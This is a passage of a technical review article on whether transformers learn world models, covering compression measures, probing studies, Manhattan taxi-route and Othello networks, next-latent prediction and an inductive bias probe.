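They compared it with the average scores of 47 open models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. At the level of single tokens, the rank correlation with performance was 0.52 for optimality and −0.38 for complexity. Expressivity alone had almost no correlation with performance (0.08).

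The strongest correlation, 0.76, was with preference information. Conklin and colleagues measured this information by running pairs of responses to the same prompt through each model, with each response labeled "preferred" or "rejected". Conklin describes training on such preferences as changing the target, which also changes what counts as relevant. Llama models with this extra training consistently held more preference information than those without it. Among Google's Gemma models, only the latest generation tested showed a consistent effect.

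### How much the ratio can show

The ratio is at most 1 because *Z* is computed from *X* and therefore can't hold more information about *Y* than about *X*. But for most data, even the best possible representation scores less than 1. For example, if *X* is a fair coin flip and *Y* matches it 90% of the time, a representation that stores the flip exactly holds 1 bit about *X* and 0.53 bits about *Y*. Its ratio is therefore 0.53, even though it stores nothing unnecessary. If the representation instead stores the wrong result 40% of the time, it holds only 0.019 bits about *Y*, but its ratio rises to 0.64.

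Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is looser than the true one, which they couldn't compute for the largest vocabularies. Comparing models on the same text can still be informative, but a rising ratio doesn't prove that a model has dropped only useless information. With labels of three or four tokens, expressivity fell along with complexity. They think this is because the text before and after a given point is so similar in kind that a model can hardly compress one without the other.

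The fall in single-token complexity is also ambiguous, because the model may have either dropped information or added context. If the vectors for "street" come to depend more on the rest of the sentence, they spread out in more directions, and the estimate of information about the current token goes down.

The labels also cover at most four tokens, because longer ones occur too rarely in the sample for a usable estimate. The last four moves of a 20-move route don't determine the traveller's corner, which can also be reached by routes with different endings. The estimator therefore can't show whether a model merges the routes that lead to the same corner, which is a separate test from how many bits its vectors hold. Labels of up to four tokens still account for most of the information in the vectors, and a traveller's position after a long route would have to be in the remainder. In the better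 models, a smaller share of the information was about the current token and a larger share was about the few tokens before it.

The rank correlation of 0.52 between optimality and performance accounts for about 27% of the variance in the models' ranks. Models in the same family share much of their design and training data, so there are fewer than 47 independent cases. Better data could also improve both compression and scores. Optimality had almost no correlation with instruction following (0.07). The result for preference information may be partly circular, because the preferred response is often the more correct one, and a model whose vectors separate good answers from bad ones should do well on tests of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers suggest using optimality to decide when to stop training, but they haven't yet tried it.

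*Y* consists of the tokens that follow, so even a perfect score would concern text rather than the state of the world. For example, a traveller's habit of continuing east would count as relevant because it helps predict those tokens.

### Human categories

Human categories are one way to judge whether a model merges the right things. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) collected 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture, from three 1970s psychology studies. People in those studies had also rated how typical each item was of its category, with a robin, for example, rated a more typical bird than a bat.

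The researchers took vectors for these words from more than 40 models, mostly by placing each word in the sentence "This is a ...". They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the clusters' agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size. The main text gives an average of about 0.45 for the vectors that enter a network before any context, but that figure is doubtful because the detailed results in the appendix are all below 0.3.

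The models preserved typicality less well. Shani and colleagues compared human typicality ratings with how closely each item's vector aligned with the vector for its category name. For most models, the rank correlation was below 0.2. The layers that separated categories best usually matched the human ratings less closely than the input vectors did.

This suggests that models keep broad categories but lose much of the gradation within them. However, comparing an item's vector with the vector for its category name is a crude test. A probe might detect typicality in a direction that this comparison misses, so the weak correlations don't show that models have discarded it.

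The paper's boldest conclusion is that language models compress more aggressively than people do. It rests on a score for any grouping *C* of the items, where lower is better:

$$\mathcal{L}=I(X;C)+\beta\cdot\text{distortion}$$

Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group. The clusters from the models' vectors scored better than the human categories in every comparison. However, k-means looks for groups that minimize this distance in the model's own vector space, so the human categories had almost no chance of scoring better. The comparison shows that people's groups are not the tightest clusters in a model's space, but it is weak evidence of how people compress information.

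Among 13 models, the score had no significant correlation with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (*r* = −0.20, *p* = 0.51). This is compatible with the link that Conklin and colleagues found, because they measured vectors in running text, whereas Shani and colleagues grouped isolated words. "More compressed" can therefore refer to quite different properties of a model, not all of which correlate with ability.

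The categories appeared early in training. Across 57 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 within the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then rose slowly. Over the rest of training, the layer with the best agreement shifted from layer 29 to layer 23, closer to the middle of the network.

### Which parts of a state models keep

*Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) uses a planning puzzle to test which parts of a state language models keep. An agent stands at one of a row of containers that hold objects such as a key or a letter. It can move left or right, pick objects up and put them down, and it must produce a given arrangement in as few steps as possible.

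They borrowed three levels of abstraction from reinforcement learning. The most detailed preserves the dynamics, so it merges two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to the same merged state. A coarser level preserves the long-run value of every action, and can therefore merge states with different dynamics. The coarsest preserves only the best next action. In the puzzle, predicting what any sequence of moves would do requires knowing the contents of every container, while choosing the next move may only require knowing that the letter is next and lies to the left. Container names such as "Basket A" don't matter at any of these levels.

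Probes then tried to recover each property from the vector at the last token, from which the model predicts its next action. For the 7-billion-weight model Mistral, the results were as follows, where 0 is no better than random guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Property | Coarsest level that needs it | Two examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next object | Best action | 46 | 92 |
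| Next object to handle | Best action | 32 | 83 |
| Agent's location | Action values | 59 | 99 |
| Objects within reach | Action values | 54 | 95 |
| Current contents of all containers | Dynamics | 8 | 9 |
| Names of the containers | None | 18 | 18 |

Fine-tuning on solved puzzles raised the success rate from 2% to 92%. It made the vector much more informative about what to do, but hardly more informative about the world as a whole. Other fine-tuned models showed the same pattern. When Li, Cao and Cheung changed the puzzle so that the agent had to paint objects, probes could also recover whether a nearby object lacked a given colour, so the information in the vector depended on the task.

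However, the full layout missing from the last vector was still available elsewhere in the model. In a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, probes located objects almost perfectly (96 on the same scale) from the vectors at the words for those objects in the prompt. A transformer can look up these earlier vectors, so a probe on a single vector can make a model appear to have discarded more information than it has.

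These models are old, but a more recent experiment also found that fine-tuned planners keep only part of the state. Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026), in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, fine-tuned Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, on two planning problems. In one, Blocksworld, an arm stacks blocks into a required arrangement. Linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether an action was legal. They could also predict whether the arm was empty, but they did poorly on which block was on top of which, the main part of the state. This poor result may be partly due to the probes' training data, which contains few positive examples because most pairs of blocks are not stacked on each other.

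Emami and colleagues checked how often a model gave every legal action a higher probability than every illegal one. A model fine-tuned on random legal moves did so in about 80% of the Blocksworld tests, compared with only 9% for one fine-tuned on efficient solutions. Probes could nevertheless detect whether actions were legal from both models' internal representations. Training only on efficient solutions should lower the probability of legal but pointless moves, so the low score doesn't show that the model can't distinguish legal moves from illegal ones.

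Training on random moves did not improve every aspect of the models' planning. On puzzles with more blocks than in training, the models trained on plain random moves never reached the goal. Models trained on random moves that never returned to an earlier state solved 53% of the six-block puzzles, compared with 59% for those trained on efficient solutions. Li, Cao and Cheung had also found that adding random moves to the training solutions did not necessarily improve how well models encoded the world's dynamics.

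### Why models keep what the next token does not need

A list of legal turns is enough to predict the next move on the street grid, but models often represent more than the next token requires. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trace this to how gradients flow through a transformer. They call a feature useless at some point in a text if a perfect predictor of the next token would not need it there.

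For the vector at any given position and layer, the gradient of the loss splits exactly into three parts:

$$\nabla L=\nabla L_{\text{direct}}+\nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}}+\nabla L_{\text{shared}}$$

The direct part comes from the next token's loss, passes through the vector, and favours features that help predict that token. The pre-cached part comes from the loss on later tokens. Later positions can use the vector through attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, so training also favours features that help only with later predictions. The shared part doesn't pass through the vector. It arises because a transformer applies the same weights at every position. If keeping track of the corner helps near the edge of the grid, those weights will also compute the corner in the middle of the grid, even where all four turns are legal.

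Rofin and colleagues tested this on small tasks. In one, a network reads a run of random tokens and then has to output whichever token appeared most often. While it is reading, knowing the most frequent token so far doesn't help it predict the next one, which is random. They turned off pre-caching by blocking the gradients that pass from later predictions to earlier vectors, and turned off sharing by giving the two halves of the text separate weights. Probes recovered the most frequent token least reliably with both off, and more reliably when either one was allowed. In a harder task, where the network had to find the token that most often followed "A", it never learned the solution without pre-caching.

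The researchers also trained a network on random legal games of Othello, in which two players place disks on a board of 64 squares. Li, Cao and Cheung had argued that probing such a network for the board position proves little, because most of the position follows from the list of legal moves, which the network has to predict anyway. Squares that don't affect the legal moves are a cleaner test. Probes recovered the state of these squares less well than that of the others, and the gap grew in deeper layers, but the probes still did better than chance.

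The gradients explain both results. Over the whole of training, the direct part of the gradient promoted the squares that affected the legal moves (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 12.4 on the researchers' measure of influence) but had no clear effect on the other squares (−4.7 to 2.7). The shared part (2.9 to 9.9) and the pre-cached part (0.6 to 3.1) did promote the other squares. In this network, then, pressure from the next move alone favours something like a list of legal moves, while the other two parts of the gradient push towards the full state.

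Blocking pre-caching in small language models trained on children's stories raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but barely affected how well probes could recover parts of speech and grammatical relations. These features directly help to predict the next word, so the models can learn them without pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues removed features one at a time from the finished 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, because tracing gradients through the training of a large model would take too much computation. They compared how each removal affected the next token with how it affected later ones. Features for computer code and other formal structure were especially common at both extremes, among those that mainly affected the next token and those that mainly affected later tokens. The features that mainly affected later tokens were less useful than others for predicting, from the current vector,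 which words would come a few positions later. So keeping information for later use doesn't necessarily mean planning the next few words. Because the measurements cover only the finished model, they don't show how the features developed.

Pre-caching gives a network a reason to count the disks in tall Connect-4 long before a column is full, as long as a column fills up within the stretch of text the network trains on. It gives the network an equally good reason to store the fact that a writer spelled "colour" with a *u* in the first paragraph, because the word may appear again in the tenth.

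## Whether models treat different routes to the same state alike

Vafa and colleagues test whether a network gives the same answers after two routes to the same corner, which neither bit counts nor probes on single vectors show. They use the network's outputs to compare the moves it allows after each route, and they also look for differences that only appear many moves later.

### Scoring the point where two states part

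Suppose every street in the four-by-four grid is one-way, so that the traveller can only go east or north. From (1,1), the traveller can make two moves east and two north. From (2,1), the traveller can make only one move east and two north. At both corners, the next move can be either east or north.

Eight continuations are legal from both corners, such as "east" and "north, east, north". Vafa and colleagues call this set the Myhill–Nerode interior of the pair, after the theorem about distinguishing states. The boundary contains the shortest continuations that separate the two corners. Each is legal from (1,1) but not from (2,1), and goes wrong only at its last move. If *L*(*q*) is the set of legal continuations from state *q*, then

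$$\mathrm{MNB}(q_1,q_2)=\{a_1\dots a_k\in L(q_1)\setminus L(q_2)\;:\;a_1\dots a_j\in L(q_1)\cap L(q_2)\text{ for all }j<k\}$$

Here the boundary has six sequences, each ending with its second move east: "east, east"; "north, east, east"; "east, north, east"; and the three that include two moves north.

A model's own boundary between two routes consists of the shortest continuations that it accepts after the first route but not after the second. Language models give almost every token some probability, so Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives every token in it more than a minimum probability, usually 1%. Recall is the share of continuations in the true boundary that the model accepts after the first route but not after the second. Precision is the share of the model's boundary that reflects a real difference between the states.

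For example, suppose a model makes no mistakes after "east, north" but makes two after "east, east, north". It accepts a second move east if a move north comes in between, and it rejects the legal sequence "north, north, east". Its boundary is therefore "east, east", "north, east, east" and "north, north, east". Only the first two are real differences between the corners, so its precision is 2/3. It separates the corners on three of the six true boundary members, so its recall is 1/2.

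The distinction scores are precision and recall, averaged over pairs of different states. The compression score uses pairs of routes that lead to the same state. The true boundary between two such routes is empty, so any difference the model draws between them is a mistake. A pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is also empty, and 0 otherwise.

A predictor that accepts every move gets a perfect compression score because its answers never differ, but its distinction recall is 0. A predictor that stores each route as a separate case can get perfect distinction recall but a compression score of 0. The predictor that tracks the corner does well on both.

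Compression is a strict test. Vafa and colleagues sample 30 continuations after one route, each running to the end of the journey. The pair of routes fails if any token in those continuations has a probability below the threshold after the other route. Continuations of 70 moves require about 2,100 checks per pair, so a model that independently failed one check in 3,000 would fail about half of all pairs. A score of 0.5 can therefore result from frequent errors about the state or from very rare errors on single tokens.

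### Manhattan from taxi directions

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues used the start and end points of New York taxi rides from early 2014 and a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets connecting them. Each training text names an origin and a destination, lists the compass direction of every move, and finishes with an end marker. The state therefore consists of the current intersection and the destination. The training data did not include the map.

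The researchers generated three sets of routes: the shortest route for each ride (120 million tokens), the shortest routes under randomly simulated traffic (1.7 billion), and random walks through the streets (4.7 billion). They trained transformers from scratch on each set, with 89 million weights for the first set and 1.5 billion for each of the other two.

All three networks learned to navigate. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were valid, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe could read the current intersection from each network's last layer in more than 90% of cases. The new scores were much less flattering:

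| Training routes | Top next move is legal | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but in half of the cases it treated two routes to the same state differently. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the very next move, its compression score was 100%, so the differences appeared later. The score also depends on the minimum probability used as a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% raised compression to 0.79 and left distinction recall at 0.97. Lowering it to one in a million raised compression to 0.99 but reduced recall to 0.11. None of the thresholds they tried made the network look like the true map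 on all three scores.

As with the planners trained only on efficient solutions, the other two networks may have low distinction recall partly because they assign less than 1% probability to wasteful turns that they could identify as legal.

Forcing the networks off their routes better tests whether they can use the streets they have learned. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of the moves with random legal ones and had the network continue from there. Replacing 1% of the moves cut the shortest-route network's success rate from 99% to 69%, and replacing 10% cut it to 8%. The random-walk network still succeeded 97% of the time when half of its moves were replaced. When three-quarters were replaced, it succeeded 74% of the time, or 51% if the replacement was always the legal move to which the network gave the lowest probability.

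Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the map each network seemed to follow. They sampled each network's routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections and fed them to an algorithm that uses real streets where possible and adds a new one only when a route can't be followed otherwise. The map from the random-walk network contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. As a control, the researchers mislabelled random moves in correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network had not just made occasional mistakes while following an accurate map.

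### Othello games and seating puzzles

Othello networks show the same contrast between purposeful and random training data. Vafa and colleagues scored two existing networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. Both nearly always predicted legal moves. The random-game network scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, while the championship network scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall. When the researchers replaced 10% of each network's moves with other legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the random-game network.

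Random training data probably helps because it includes positions that good players and efficient drivers avoid, and because it makes all legal moves roughly equally likely, so every mistake about legality raises the loss.

Vafa and colleagues tested large language models with puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that the statements so far still allow. For example, "A is sitting in seat 2" and "B is two seats away from C" lead to the same state, because both put A in the middle and leave open which side B is on. The researchers gave a model two sets of statements that led to the same state and asked whether a further statement was possible. They tried five further statements per state, and the model failed if its answers differed between the two sets for any of them.

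GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements fully determined the arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters had the highest compression score of the eight models, 0.53, which conflicts with the statement in the paper's text that every model scored below 40%.

These models could write out their reasoning before answering, so a failure may come from a slip in the reasoning rather than a wrong picture of the seats. If a model judged each statement correctly five times out of six, with independent errors, it would give matching answers to all five about 20% of the time. GPT-4's score is therefore about what moderately unreliable judgement would produce. The score shows that GPT-4's answers depended on how the prompt described the situation, but it doesn't explain why. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier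 and are far behind the current best, and no rerun of the puzzles on models from 2025 or 2026 is known.

### The map inside the random-walk network

A test of outputs can't distinguish a network with a bad map from one that has a good map but sometimes tracks its position incorrectly. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the random-walk taxi network and concluded that it has a good map.

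They first computed a vector for every intersection by averaging the network's vectors over many visits to it and subtracting the average over all intersections. At layer 18 of 48, they could then identify the taxi's current intersection on new rides by finding the closest match. This worked at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

To check that the network uses these vectors, they "teleported" the taxi. Take two intersections, *X* and *T*, that are both one move from the destination but in different directions. The prompt brings the taxi to *X*. At layer 11, the researchers subtract the vector for *X* from the network's current vector *h* and add the one for *T*:

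$$h\leftarrow h+1.5\,u_T-1.5\,u_X$$

If the network relies on this part of the vector, its next move should now be the one that leads from *T* to the destination. This happened in 93% of 200 sampled cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with the vectors of random intersections. Across the whole map, the edit worked in most cases for 94% of the testable intersections, and at least once for 99.3%.

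Beckmann and colleagues also tested whether the model represents the streets that connect intersections. In one test, they inserted an intersection's vector into an otherwise neutral prompt, followed it with a move, and checked which intersection's vector grew the most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. In another test, they trained a linear probe for each direction to predict the next intersection's vector. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections left out of their training.

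The evidence for streets is weaker than the evidence for intersections. The probes show that the network contains the information but not that it uses it. The insertion test does involve an intervention, but when the researchers followed a smaller network through training, the test's results got worse over most of the run while almost everything else improved. The researchers now prefer the probes.

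The network also tracks the taxi's position much like the predictor that stores only the corner. When the researchers erased the position information from the vectors of earlier moves, their accuracy at reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8% on rides of about 30 moves. Keeping that information for the last six moves restored accuracy to 91.7%. Erasing the information about which moves the taxi had made barely changed accuracy. So the network updates a recent estimate of the taxi's position at each step instead of working through the whole route again.

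The network chooses among legal moves using what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, two directions in its vectors that together encode the bearing of the destination. They could set the compass to any bearing, and the taxi would head that way with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the compass, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the taxi's success rate in reaching distant destinations fell from 94% to 23%.

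### How a good map produces illegal turns

This network stores more than 4,500 intersections in vectors of 1,600 numbers, which allow only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Just 244 dimensions contain 90% of the variation among the intersection vectors. The angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour averages 48 degrees.

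Because of this overlap, an intersection partly activates others. If the network writes its position with a strength of 100, the nearest neighbour registers about 67. The right intersection still scores highest, but its lead shrinks as the signal weakens, while the noise from the rest of the vector does not. With thousands of candidates, a wrong intersection may then score higher.

Most such errors do no harm because the network tends to represent intersections with the same legal moves by similar vectors. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by their legal moves and found that 91% of the vectors were closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. They call this affordance packing. If the network mistakes one intersection for another that also allows only north and east, its next move is still legal. It can then recover its true position from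 the estimates at earlier moves.

Affordance packing seems to begin as a shortcut. At one point in the training of the smaller network, the researchers could read the exact set of legal moves from the vectors for 98% of intersections, but they could reliably identify only 22% of intersections. The network first grouped intersections by what the traveller could do next and later separated them within each group, which is the same order in which computational mechanics constructs states.

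Illegal moves occur when the position signal is too weak for the packing to help. In harmless slips, the signal had a median strength of 360, and the mistaken intersection usually shared all its legal moves with the right one. In a quarter of the failures, the signal was about 244, and the mistaken intersection shared only a third of its legal moves with the right one. In another 29%, the signal was about 171, and the strongest wrong intersection had almost nothing in common with the right one. In 24%, the right intersection was still the strongest, but several wrong ones together made an illegal move more likely. In 16%, a signal for giving up the journey came with unusually high noise. Removing the noise from the position part of the vector eliminated 63% to 90% of the probability of illegal moves, depending on the type of failure.

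The original tests of the random-walk network all created these conditions. In the rides used to reconstruct the maps, the start and destination were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. The taxi made an illegal move on 8.5% of these rides. More than half of these failures happened after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, a situation that made up 5.4% of the test and 0.1% of the training data. Such clustered errors may distort a map more than the evenly scattered mistakes in Vafa and colleagues' control.

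The detours had a similar effect. A single forced move disrupted the position signal no more than a move the network chose did. But the least likely legal move almost always leads away from the destination, so forcing it repeatedly left the taxi far from its goal late in the ride, on a route unlike any in training.

This analysis changes the compression result the most. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test. In every pair, the network had correctly placed both routes at the same intersection, so the errors arose somewhere in the continuations. To confirm this, they kept pairs of 12-move routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score fell from 0.983 for destinations at most four moves away to 0.167 for destinations more than 60 moves away, even though the network still located both routes correctly. For this network,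 then, the score mainly measures how reliably it can continue a route over a long distance.

The compression score can also overstate what a network has learned. Very early in training, the smaller network stayed on real streets in only 1.8% of rides, yet it scored 0.404 on compression because it continued both routes to the same state in the same wrong way.

As a final test, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move:

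| Measure | Original network | With stronger position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Success with adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

This removed about two-thirds of the rides with illegal moves, but only a quarter of the detour failures and a third of the compression failures. Losing track of its location is clearly part of the network's problem, but the intervention doesn't show that it is the whole problem. The remaining failures could still have the same cause, since strengthening the signal at one layer may be an imperfect repair.

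### Networks with poor maps

The defence covers only networks trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, and the street probes were right 23.5% of the time. In the network trained on simulated traffic, the figures were 17.1% and 12.2%. But both networks had a working goal compass, so they could head in roughly the right direction without a good map of the streets in between. This fits their excellent performance on ordinary rides and the sharp drop after a few detours.

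Averaging vectors may understate what these networks contain. In a separate comparison on the shortest-route network, a trained probe read the taxi's position with 92% accuracy, against 54% for the averages. But attempts to teleport the taxi using the probe's directions succeeded only about 20% of the time. Evidently, a probe can find the position in a form that has little influence on the network's next move.

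### Predicting the next vector

If the training data matter this much, the training goal might too. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can always look up earlier tokens, so ordinary training doesn't require it to gather everything relevant into its current vector. Their method, NextLat, adds a small second network that receives the transformer's final vector *h*ₜ and the next token, and has to predict the transformer's next final vector. It can repeat this for *d* steps, feeding its own predictions back in. The added loss is the average error:

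$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{next-}h}=\mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\ell\left(h_{t+i},\hat h_{t+i}\right)\right]$$

Here *ĥ* is a prediction and *ℓ* measures its distance from the real vector. The total loss is the sum of this term, the usual next-token loss, and a smaller term that compares the next-token probabilities from the real and predicted vectors. Developers can discard the second network after training.

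On the street grid, this would favour a vector that encodes the current corner over one that encodes only the list of legal turns, because the current list and the next move don't determine the next list. Teoh and colleagues prove that if a model predicts both the next token and the next vector perfectly, the current vector contains everything in the history that helps to predict the rest of the text.

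The proof rules out vectors that keep too little information, but a vector that stored the entire route would still satisfy both conditions, since updating it only requires adding the latest move to the end. Any tendency to merge routes must therefore come from the vectors' limited size or from training, and experiments are needed to show whether models have this tendency.

Teoh and colleagues trained deep, narrow transformers with 88 million weights on the taxi random walks, for six passes through the data instead of one. With ordinary training, the network scored 0.65 on compression and reached its destination in 85% of rides with random detours. With NextLat, it scored 0.71 and reached 95%, and its final vectors varied in about 53 dimensions instead of 160. Another method, which predicts several future tokens, matched NextLat on detours and nearly matched it on dimensions, but its compression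 score was only 0.64.

These scores aren't comparable with the original 0.50, because Teoh and colleagues tested only destinations up to 50 moves away, and compression falls with distance. When Beckmann and colleagues scored the same networks using the original procedure, ordinary training gave 0.523 and NextLat 0.556. Success with adversarial detours rose by only one percentage point. NextLat made a larger difference inside the networks, where the street probes improved from 81.9% to 94.8% and position tracking failed in 0.24% of moves instead of 0.56%. NextLat therefore seems to improve the map and position tracking more than observable behaviour.

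In another small experiment, Teoh and colleagues trained models to track five objects through a series of 12 rearrangements. They then ran the second network, the part that is discarded, by itself on series of 36, starting from the transformer's first vector. The second network stayed above 95% accuracy, while the transformer could not handle the longer series.

There is much less evidence from language. The researchers trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. NextLat raised average accuracy on standard benchmarks from 58.8% to at most 59.2% and made next-token prediction slightly worse. The researchers did not test whether these language models treated equivalent descriptions alike.

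### Why one step may not be enough

Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, object to a related family of methods. They define a world model as a probability distribution over the next state that one can apply repeatedly to its own outputs, but training a network to minimize squared error on the next vector gives only the average next vector.

In their simplest example, a number shrinks to 0.9 times its value at each step and then receives random noise with a variance of 1. The best prediction for the next step is 0.9 times the current value. Repeating that prediction for *K* steps gives an expected squared error of

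$$R_K=\frac{1-0.9^{2K}}{1-0.9^2}$$

This is 1 after one step and about 5.1 after 16, even though the learned rule is perfect. Simulating possible futures requires adding fresh noise at each step. If the rule is nonlinear, even the predicted average is wrong. Suppose the next value is the square of the current one plus the same noise. Starting from 0, repeating the best one-step prediction gives 0 after two steps, but the true average is 1.

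Wang and colleagues also consider a point moving around a circle when the predictor receives only its horizontal position. A single position doesn't reveal whether the point is moving left or right. A predictor that used one observation had an error of 0.778 after 16 steps, compared with 0.056 for one that used the last eight. Both learned from one-step predictions, so in this case having enough observations to determine the point's state mattered more than training on longer futures.

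Their argument is about LeNEPA, a method for time series such as sensor readings, and only part of it applies to NextLat. NextLat's second network receives the actual next token, and in the taxi data an intersection and a move determine the next intersection. Only the next move is uncertain, and the transformer still assigns a probability to each possible move. The transformer can also see the whole history, and in the taxi experiment NextLat trained on eight steps, not one.

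A small error on each step is still weak evidence of accuracy over a long journey, especially if the network feeds its own mistakes back in. The random-walk taxi network has the same weakness, even without next-vector training. It can take thousands of correct steps and still fail on the long, unusual rides where its position signal fades.

### A faithful map, used unreliably

Both sides of the taxi dispute can be largely right about the random-walk network. Its vectors contain an accurate map, and changing the position encoded in them changes its moves accordingly. But its outputs are not fully coherent, because it doesn't always allow the same continuations after two routes to the same place. By Vafa and colleagues' definition, it has not recovered Manhattan's street map. They inferred from bad routes that the internal map was bad too, which is wrong for this network but appears to be right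 for the two networks trained on shortest routes.

To fix the network, it matters whether a wrong turn comes from a missing street or a weak position signal. More training on long rides might strengthen the signal, but it would be an indirect way to teach the network missing streets. The internal map also doesn't provide an easy way to chart an unknown city, because Beckmann and colleagues needed the real map of Manhattan to locate the taxi at each step and compute the vectors.

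Recent tests of language-model agents suggest a similar gap between information and action, although none compares two routes to the same state. In one exercise from *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), an agent moves files, some of which are locked, and then reads that the locks have changed. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, moved the file that was now locked in 17 pairs of cases and the unlocked one in only 4. With its own written reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked one in 37. Changing just the sentences about the lock in that reasoning shifted what a probe read from the model's vectors, but it changed the move in only one pair.

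*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an agent in a setting with walls, a key and a door. Before the agent started to reason, probes identified without error whether it had the key and whether the door was open. In three of its failures, the agent correctly wrote that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. These cases are illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

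## Whether learned structure carries over to new tasks

The taxi network trained on random walks contains an accurate map of Manhattan, but researchers tested it only on continuing routes. People can use a map for new tasks. Someone who learns that a few intersections are in a parking zone can guess which nearby intersections are too, regardless of the route they took to get there. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether trained networks reuse what they have learned in this way.

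### The inductive bias probe

Any set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner has to favour some rules over others when it meets a new case. These preferences are its inductive bias. A model that has organised its knowledge around states should favour rules that depend only on the state. When there are finitely many states, the probe works like this:

1. Flip a coin for every state to label it 0 or 1.
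2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained model on 100 inputs, each with the label of its state.
3. Record the copy's answers on other inputs.
4. Start again with new labels, for 100 rounds in all.

The labels are random, so nobody can say what the right answer is for a state that the copy has never seen labelled. The probe ignores accuracy and measures which answers change together from round to round. If *m*_D is the model after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, and *φ*(*x*) is the state that input *x* leads to, the two scores are

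$$\text{R-IB}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{m_D(x)=m_D(x')\}\,\big|\,\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=1-\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{m_D(x)=m_D(x')\}\,\big|\,\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

R-IB, for "respecting state", is how often two inputs with the same state get the same answer. D-IB, for "distinguishing state", is how often inputs with different states get different answers. Suppose four rounds on the street grid gave these answers:

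| Route | Corner | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, north | (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| North, east | (1,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| East, east, north | (2,1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two routes to (1,1) agree in three rounds out of four, so R-IB is 0.75. The route to (2,1) disagrees with one of them once and with the other twice, or three times out of eight, so D-IB is 0.375. A model that tracked the corner perfectly would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of about 0.5, because two coin flips differ half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. As with the compression and distinction scores, a model needs to do well on both.

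### Orbits without forces

The main experiment is about planets. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that planets move along ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits as well as Kepler did would also learn Newton's law.

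A transformer with 109 million weights trained on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. The tokens encoded the planets' positions at regular intervals, with each coordinate divided into 7,000 bins. On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. For predictions one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is.

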